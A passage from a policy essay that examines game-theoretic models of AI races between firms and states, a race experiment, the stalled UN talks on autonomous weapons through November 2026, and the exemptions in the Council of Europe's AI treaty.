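This case is a prisoner's dilemma, and regulation would help both teams. If the chance of a setback is 20%, two unsafe teams get 0.6 each, which is more than two safe teams get, so a rule that made them slow down would leave both worse off. If the chance is 90%, an unsafe team gets 0.15 against a safe one. A team facing a safe rival then does best by being safe too, and safe behaviour spreads without regulation.

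In general, if *s* is now the speed of an unsafe team and *p* is the chance of a setback, the teams are better off all being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safe behaviour spreads by itself when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For a speed of 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%, and regulation is useful only when *p* is between them. When the prize is a long way off, safe teams tend to do better anyway, and under some conditions the group would gain from taking more risks.

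The "group" consists only of the racing teams. Han and colleagues got the same results when a setback also hit the other racers, but they did not count harm to people outside the race. Investors might reasonably accept a 20% chance of losing their money to get a product sooner, but a 20% chance of a disaster that killed bystanders would be much harder to justify. The model is therefore a poor argument for light regulation of AI that could cause such a disaster.

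### Races between companies

Some of this work is about companies, and it is unclear how far it applies to states. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe responsible development as a collective action problem. They think companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly may already be too weak, and that competition could weaken them further, even though all companies would gain from cooperating. They leave open whether the same problem would arise if governments led or supported development.

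*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

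Firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

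A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The same may not be true of the United States and China, because no authority can make them merge or limit their resources, as a government can with its companies.

### "The Manhattan Trap" and the replies to it

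People who want the United States to race usually argue that the first country to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every cognitive task) would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument. It also assumes that states understand the stakes and care most about their own survival, and argues that these assumptions are reasons to cooperate.

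One argument against racing begins with the danger of war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack a rival's data centres before the rival finished building it. The project's size would make it hard to keep secret. And racing would not produce much of a lead if the other country could steal the results.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its own AI system. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a system would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy the race was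 meant to defend.

If all this is right, the contest is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In the earlier stag hunt, a state had to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would be careful. With these payoffs, confidence above one-ninth, or about 11%, is enough. They therefore think a treaty could work even if verification was far from perfect.

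However, the same paper gives an example in which a state would race. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will, and the United States considers China building it just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

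The required confidence differs so much because a race destroys most of what the states could have had in the first example, while in the second the United States expects to be fine nine times out of ten. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate how likely loss of control is and put no numbers on the risk of war. Their conclusion holds only if those risks are large and governments believe that they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

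The most serious reply is that even a huge risk may not change what a state does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race in which a catastrophe harms both rivals equally, whoever causes it. In an invented example, winning is worth 5, losing is worth −5, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that does *D* in harm to each side. Building first is then worth 5 − 0.1*D*, and letting the rival build is worth −5 − 0.1*D*. The expected harm is the same in both cases, so building first is better by 10 however large *D* is, and both sides race as if there were no danger.

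The reply works only if the rival will build anyway. Suppose instead that restraint gives a 50% chance that nobody builds, an outcome worth 0. Restraint is then worth −2.5 − 0.05*D*, which is better than building first if *D*, the size of the catastrophe, is more than 150, and its advantage grows as *D* increases.

Researchers disagree mostly about whether one country's restraint would affect what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than advocates think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

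In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He thought that governments alarmed enough to take the safety risk seriously would also see how much they could gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman make the same assumption about well-informed states but reach the opposite conclusion. Who is right depends on how the American and Chinese governments would respond to each other, which mathematics cannot settle.

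### An experiment and a war game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to compete in pairs as rival companies in a simple race, and 340 completed the experiment. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

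The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100. But the winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that group chose Unsafe more or less often than the others.

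The more interesting results came from looking for patterns in the data afterwards, so they are less reliable than a successful prediction would have been. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This is consistent with a small-scale arms race, but it does not prove that the rival's move caused the response.

The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was only just statistically significant after adjusting for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.113).

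These results are hard to apply to governments. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game included no shared catastrophe. Two Unsafe players also earned more in each round than two Safe ones, which gave pairs little reason to cooperate. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that states would risk a disaster to avoid losing.

War games come closer to international politics because their players can threaten and fight each other. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that a competitor that is behind might attack rather than cut its own safety precautions, a choice that most of the models leave out. But the players do not face real casualties, and the designers decide which moves are available. The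 game therefore cannot establish how likely such a war is, although it shows that experienced people can find one plausible.

### Which quantities researchers have measured

Han and colleagues built their model partly because there was so little data on the AI race. The later models still take most of their numbers from assumption:

| Quantity | Evidence from real rivalries between states |
|---|---|
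| Gap in capability | Partly measurable. Historians can count missiles, and testers can compare released AI models but not secret ones |
| Decisiveness of the race | No direct measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how certain scientists sounded |
| Enmity | None of the models estimates it from data |
| Speed gained by cutting safety | None for AI. Han and colleagues use 1.5 as an example, and the experiment used the same figure |
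| Chance of a shared disaster | No record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it |

The gap is the easiest of these to measure, but a government's beliefs about it may matter more, as the American mistake about Soviet missiles shows. Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it began to spend relatively less on safety.

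Enmity, *e*, is probably the hardest parameter to measure. Hostile speeches and sanctions show that two governments distrust each other, but *e* measures how bad leaders think a rival's success would be compared with a catastrophe that hits everyone. Leaders may never have made that comparison, and they would have reasons to exaggerate if asked. The results depend heavily on enmity. With a gap of 0.2 in the 2013 model, raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

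## Autonomous weapons and the contest over where to regulate them, 2013 to 2026

Governments have debated autonomous weapons since 2013, longer than almost any other use of AI, and much of the debate has been about which forum should host it. The United Nations describes these as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the legal news service Jurist. About a hundred states want a treaty to ban or restrict them, but several of the countries that make the most advanced weapons do not.

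### How the issue reached the CCW

The first debate took place in the UN Human Rights Council. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a law professor who reported to the council on unlawful killings, urged states to halt work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to discuss the subject themselves.

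The CCW was a sensible choice because it exists to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, its delegations include military lawyers, and the main military powers all belong to it. In 1995 its members had banned blinding lasers before armies began to use them widely, which campaigners saw as an encouraging precedent. But the CCW works by consensus, so moving the issue there from the Human Rights Council, which can decide by majority vote, gave every military power a veto.

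Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Many states wanted to start treaty negotiations at the review conference of December 2021, but opponents limited the group to discussion. In 2023 the members asked the group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument and to report to the next review conference in November 2026. They did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

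### How consensus works and whom it suits

Under the CCW's consensus rule, the chair proposes a text and adopts it if no state objects, so a reluctant state can let it pass by staying silent. The rule also covers the agenda and the rules of procedure. Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that many international bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW cannot. Løvold also quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who thinks the CCW has turned consensus from an aspiration into a requirement. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty.

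Russia has long called the CCW the best place to discuss autonomous weapons. It argued in a 2024 working paper, cited by Jurist, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests within the consensus framework. The United States has focused more on what kind of document the talks should produce. In December 2021 it rejected a binding treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

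A new CCW protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia and the United States could let others adopt one and stay out. They most likely block it because a treaty can also affect countries that haven't joined. An American ally that had joined might refuse to take part in operations that used banned weapons, or to supply parts for them. A treaty would also give critics an agreed standard for judging every army. A veto in the CCW prevents these effects, at least while other states pursue a treaty only there.

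### China's narrow definition

China's position is harder to classify. In April 2018 its delegation said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Campaigners welcomed this as the first such statement from a permanent member of the UN Security Council. But in a working paper that month, China described the weapons it had in mind by five characteristics:

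- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and injure regardless of the conditions or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and can develop abilities that people did not expect.

In 2022 China used much the same list to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control and which states could regulate rather than ban.

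On the usual reading of China's definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. A drone might circle over a battlefield and recognise and attack tanks by itself, while its operator can still call it back. It is an autonomous weapon under the United Nations description, but it falls outside China's definition, both because the operator can stop it and because it attacks only tanks. Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it would be as dangerous to their own soldiers as to the enemy.

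Critics conclude that China found a way to support a ban without giving up any weapon it might build. A more generous reading is that China wanted to start by banning the worst cases, where agreement would be easiest, and regulate the rest. China's conduct does not settle which is right, because it has neither led the push for a treaty nor voted against it. China's definition shows how a state can weaken a rule without changing venue. If the CCW adopted a ban on China's terms, the ban would be binding but nearly every existing autonomous weapon would remain legal.

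### The turn to the General Assembly

By 2023 the treaty's supporters had begun to work outside the CCW as well. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in February of that year, and Austria held a larger one in Vienna in April 2024. Austria also took the issue to the United Nations General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since:

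| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against the first resolution, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. In 2025, the first year of President Trump's second term, the United States switched from voting in favour to voting against. Israel, which had previously abstained, also voted against. In the latest vote, in autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty.

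In the first of these resolutions, states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Neither opened treaty negotiations, so a vote for them is weak evidence of support for a treaty. The United States voted for both while opposing binding rules.

Besides avoiding vetoes, supporters had reason to prefer New York because the United Nations has 193 members and the CCW has 128, which leaves dozens of states with no say in Geneva. Russia has argued that parallel talks undermine the CCW. Such talks could draw attention and staff away from it, especially in small delegations, but the resolutions' sponsors kept pressing for a CCW protocol throughout.

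The Assembly has also addressed military AI more broadly, including non-weapon systems that help officers plan or choose targets. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, traces Resolutions 79/239 of 2024 and 80/58 of 2025 to the Netherlands and South Korea. Resolution 80/58 called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Resolution 80/23, also of 2025, addressed the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

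### Declarations without legal force

While the CCW discussed a treaty, some governments wrote voluntary rules. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November after talks with other governments. Its commitments include reviewing the legality of new weapons, testing AI systems thoroughly, putting senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not ban any weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

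Washington launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024 and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a document that governments could endorse or ignore:

| Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
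| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

The entry for China in 2023 follows RSIS. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report from A Coruña, does not include China among the endorsers at either earlier summit, but it treats the two summits' documents as one.

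Of the 85 states at A Coruña, 35 endorsed the document on the day. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40 endorsements, and the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since grown to 45. This is still well short of Seoul's total. A Coruña was also the first summit at which neither the United States nor China endorsed the result.

Some delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of signing joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before. The document contains 20 principles, such as clear chains of command and robust testing. It leaves out a recommendation from the summits' own expert commission for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions.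 The American and Chinese presidents have taken up that issue separately.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did. That dilemma may apply to a treaty, but it explains much less about the refusals at A Coruña, where a state could have endorsed the principles and dropped them later without breaking any law. A government that promises to test its own systems properly also gives its rivals very little to exploit. The governments that refused more likely disliked joint statements in general, or feared that voluntary principles would one day become binding.

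The summits attracted both supporters and opponents of a treaty. The states that endorsed at A Coruña include Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the seven countries that led the campaign for a binding protocol in November 2026. They also include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which European diplomats named that month among the opponents of binding rules. A government's endorsement at A Coruña is therefore weak evidence of its attitude to a treaty.

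### The expert text of September 2026

The CCW's expert group finished its work in Geneva in early September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The agreement came at a price. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises an investigation by the *Washington Post*, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Over about 15 hours behind closed doors, American and Russian diplomats got the others to drop several safeguards. The deleted passages included:

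- a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a duty to take ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike

Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller teams struggled to keep up with the changes. Consensus formally gives every state the same veto, but a state can only object to an amendment it has had time to read and understand.

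### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The week before, a separate dispute began over when and how observers could speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. At two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, Russia refused to accept an agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". It also wanted any member to be able to end the observers' session by complaining of a breach. Løvold reported that both meetings ended without an agenda.

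Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda at the opening session on Monday, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had used the same tactic against the expert group in March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told the news agency IPS that the conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Delegates met informally all week instead, which avoided the veto but excluded the observers.

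Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up 77% of its 128 members. That would exceed the two-thirds majority, 86 states, that treaty conferences require by default.

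Under consensus, the majority had to bargain with the states that objected. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
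| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). The chair's team announced the deal at 4:30 in the morning. The expert group will draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The members will then decide by consensus, so any of them can still block a binding protocol.

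Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it, and campaigners thought it nearly worthless. The Swiss view has some merit, since the old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument itself. But states are no closer to agreeing on whether to negotiate binding law, which divided them in 2021, and they have put off that question until 2028, fifteen years after the CCW took up the subject.

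### What Russia and the United States each opposed

News reports gave different accounts of who was responsible. The summary of Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to Russia's opposition, while the same headline at CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, stands above a summary that blames both Russia and the United States. A Swiss report that Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces names the United States as an opponent of a specific mandate. These accounts are compatible, because the two countries objected to different things:

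| Issue | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' right to speak | Blocked the agenda over it | Criticised Russia's conditions |
| Safeguards in the September text | Worked to remove them | Worked to remove them |
| Binding rules | Opposed them, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons | Opposed them and proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines |
| The word "negotiate" | Refused it on the last night | No separate objection on the last night in these accounts |
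| "Prohibitions and restrictions" | Refused the phrase on the last night | No separate objection on the last night in these accounts |

To satisfy both countries, the majority had already dropped its demand for a binding protocol by two o'clock on Saturday morning. Russia then held out for two further changes, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no permission to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The United States may have been content with the earlier wording, or it may have stayed quiet because Russia was already pressing for changes it wanted too.

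If the United States had dropped its opposition to binding rules, Russia would still have blocked the mandate, and the United States would probably have blocked it if Russia had given way. European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

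It is unclear whether an arms race explains why governments resist limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A government that expects its enemies to use such weapons has a reason to refuse limits on its own, but so does a government that wants no restrictions whatever its rivals do. One test is whether a government would accept limits that its rivals had verifiably accepted too. Neither Russia nor the United States offered to do so in the reported talks. This counts slightly against the race explanation, although a government might also think that nobody could verify such limits.

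### Applying the test for forum shopping

Each side has accused the other of misusing venues. An accusation of forum shopping is justified if the actor could choose between overlapping venues, used the one it preferred and thereby weakened a stricter process.

Russia meets the first two conditions. The General Assembly and the CCW can both discuss these weapons, and Russia voted against the Assembly's resolutions while defending the CCW as the proper forum. The third condition is doubtful, because Russia stayed in the CCW and used its veto rather than leaving a strict process for a lax one, and no other body was negotiating a treaty that it could have weakened by doing so. Its opposition to talks elsewhere might have delayed such negotiations, but the supporters were free to start them without Russia and chose to try the CCW again.

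The United States has a more mixed record. Its Political Declaration started a new process on overlapping subject matter, and Washington had wanted a voluntary text since at least 2021. The declaration would be a clear case of forum shopping if it had drawn governments away from the treaty campaign. The votes suggest it did not, since 152 states, including the United States, backed the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons a month after the revised declaration came out. The declaration may still have made it easier for some allies to resist a treaty by giving them other rules to cite, but that is hard to show. The United States later opposed the Assembly's 2025 resolution and stayed out of the A Coruña text. By then its behaviour looked more like a refusal to accept limits in any venue than a choice between venues.

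The treaty's supporters also chose among venues. They went to the Assembly because they could win votes there, but they wanted a stricter rule than the CCW would give them. They resemble the governments that took landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW, though they have so far not opened negotiations elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea also used two venues, but RSIS sees their resolutions as a way to bring the summits' ideas to more countries, since the same governments sponsored both the summits and the resolutions.

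A veto explains more of the deadlock than forum shopping does. Closing other venues to the opponents would have changed nothing in November 2026. The supporters needed either to change the decision rule or to go ahead without the states that objected.

### Whether supporters should leave the CCW

Several people close to the talks think the supporters should now go ahead alone. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the earlier weapons bans. Before the final deal, Løvold said the draft looked designed to keep talks in a "dysfunctional consensus process" for years, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

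Leaving the CCW can speed up negotiations. The landmine ban took little more than a year to negotiate once willing states had left. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could also be stricter. For instance, it could restore the requirement that humans check targets, which the expert group removed in September.

The case for staying is that the military powers take part. A treaty without Russia, the United States, Israel and the other states that resisted binding rules would not bind many of the armies most likely to use these weapons. Violations would also be harder to identify than with landmines. An army that gives up mines can destroy its stockpile in front of witnesses, but a drone that needs a human's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

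However, having a state in the room is useful only if it might agree to something. Suppose a strong protocol that the military powers joined would be worth 10 to the supporters, a treaty without those powers 4, and a two-year delay would cost 1. These numbers are invented. If the supporters leave now, they get 4. If they wait until 2028 with a chance *p* of getting the protocol, and leave if they fail, they can expect

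10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 1 = 3 + 6*p*.

Waiting is better when *p* is above one-sixth. But the military powers might accept only a weak protocol, worth 5 instead of 10. Waiting would then yield 3 + *p*, which matches the 4 from leaving now only if the supporters are certain to get the protocol. The decision depends as much on what Russia and the United States would sign as on whether they would sign anything.

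If supporters prepared a separate treaty while the CCW talks continue, they would lose less by waiting. They might also gain a stronger bargaining position, since Russia and the United States may prefer a mild protocol that they helped to write to a strict treaty that they did not. The threat to leave evidently did not worry the two countries enough in November, and supporters are unlikely to make it convincing if they offer concessions at three in the morning for fear of going home with nothing.

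Rauf expects the choice to depend on what the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce, and on whether the majority is willing to change venue if those talks fail. The two routes could also be combined, as they were for the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a United Nations conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The large arms exporters had helped to write it, and China joined in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

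Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if a single state blocked a good text. The expert group would first have to produce such a text, and Russia and the United States can object to every line of it there.

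## The first binding AI treaty and its exemptions, 2019 to 2026

Russia and the United States could block rules on autonomous weapons because both belong to the CCW. Rules on civil AI began in smaller groups of governments that already agreed on a good deal and did not include China. One of these groups produced the first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in 2024. The treaty imposes real duties but exempts governments in several areas where AI could do serious harm.

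### From shared principles to a treaty

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, governments and developers should make AI fair, transparent, safe and accountable. All OECD members, several other states and the European Union now support them. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Rival states could easily agree on these because they were not legally binding either.

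In June 2020, fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had proposed. They included the United States, India and the European Union, but not China. The partnership convened experts on subjects such as data and employment but wrote no rules. The United States was the last G7 country to join, and its officials presented membership partly as a way to counter China. The partnership had its secretariat at the OECD and merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

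The Council of Europe was the first of these bodies to attempt an AI treaty. It is separate from the European Union, has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. States outside Europe had joined its treaties on cybercrime and data protection, so it could hope for the same with AI.

In 2019 the Council of Europe's governments set up a committee to study the idea of a binding AI treaty. The committee's report of December 2020 compared an ordinary convention, which sets specific duties and gives people rights, with a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to apply them. According to Stoyanova (2025) in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the report listed three advantages of a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, states would accept general rules more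 readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

A second committee began work in 2022 and finished the text in March 2024. All 46 members took part, along with the European Union and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia, the Holy See, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the main sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

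China, India and Russia were absent from the talks. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 for invading Ukraine, and it had opened the talks only to outside states that shared its "values and aims". The United States had no vote, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that it and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. The study is based partly on interviews with seven people, most of whom had taken part in the negotiations.

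### What the treaty exempts

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's treaty text (2024), public authorities must meet all the treaty's obligations, and so must companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a public service.

For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each state to "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. The state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024), those measures can be voluntary and need not include new laws. A government could probably rely on a code of conduct that the companies wrote themselves. Parties may not ignore the risks these companies create, so the common criticism that the treaty leaves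 companies out is slightly overstated, but the duty is so open-ended that a breach would be hard to prove.

Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. The text adds an "understanding" that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it can also cover a company working for an intelligence service. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. No international body can overrule a government's claim that it is at stake.

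Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. The explanatory report traces this wording to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's remit. The choice of venue had therefore largely determined the exclusion before negotiations began.

Finally, Article 3(3) exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The same AI model can therefore come under very different rules depending on who is using it:

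| Use of the model | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| A welfare office decides benefit claims | All the treaty's obligations apply |
| A contractor decides the claims for the office | All the treaty's obligations apply |
| A bank decides loan applications | The state must address the risks, by means it chooses |
| An intelligence service searches for spies | Nothing, though other human rights law still applies |
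| An army plans an operation | Nothing |
| A laboratory tests the model before release | Nothing, unless the tests could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |

### Who asked for the exemptions

The Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, and its secretariat declined Stoyanova's 2025 request for them. The evidence on who wanted what comes from interviews, press reports and the drafts the negotiators published.

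The drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 covered public bodies and companies alike. They also gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Both features disappeared in July 2023. The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 still contained several provisions that are missing from the final treaty or weaker in it:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final treaty |
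|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same scope as public bodies (2022) | Each state chooses how to address the risks |
| Individuals | Rights to see records, to human review and to know when they are dealing with AI (2022) | States must provide safeguards and "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Bans | States must create mechanisms for banning or suspending certain uses (2023) | States must "assess the need" for a ban or suspension |
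| Whistleblowers | States must protect them (2023) | No such article |
| Health | States must take measures to preserve it (2023) | A mention in the preamble |

These drafts are an imperfect baseline because some of what later disappeared may never have had enough support to survive. The committee's chair and secretariat prepared the February 2023 version, and much of the December text was in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on.

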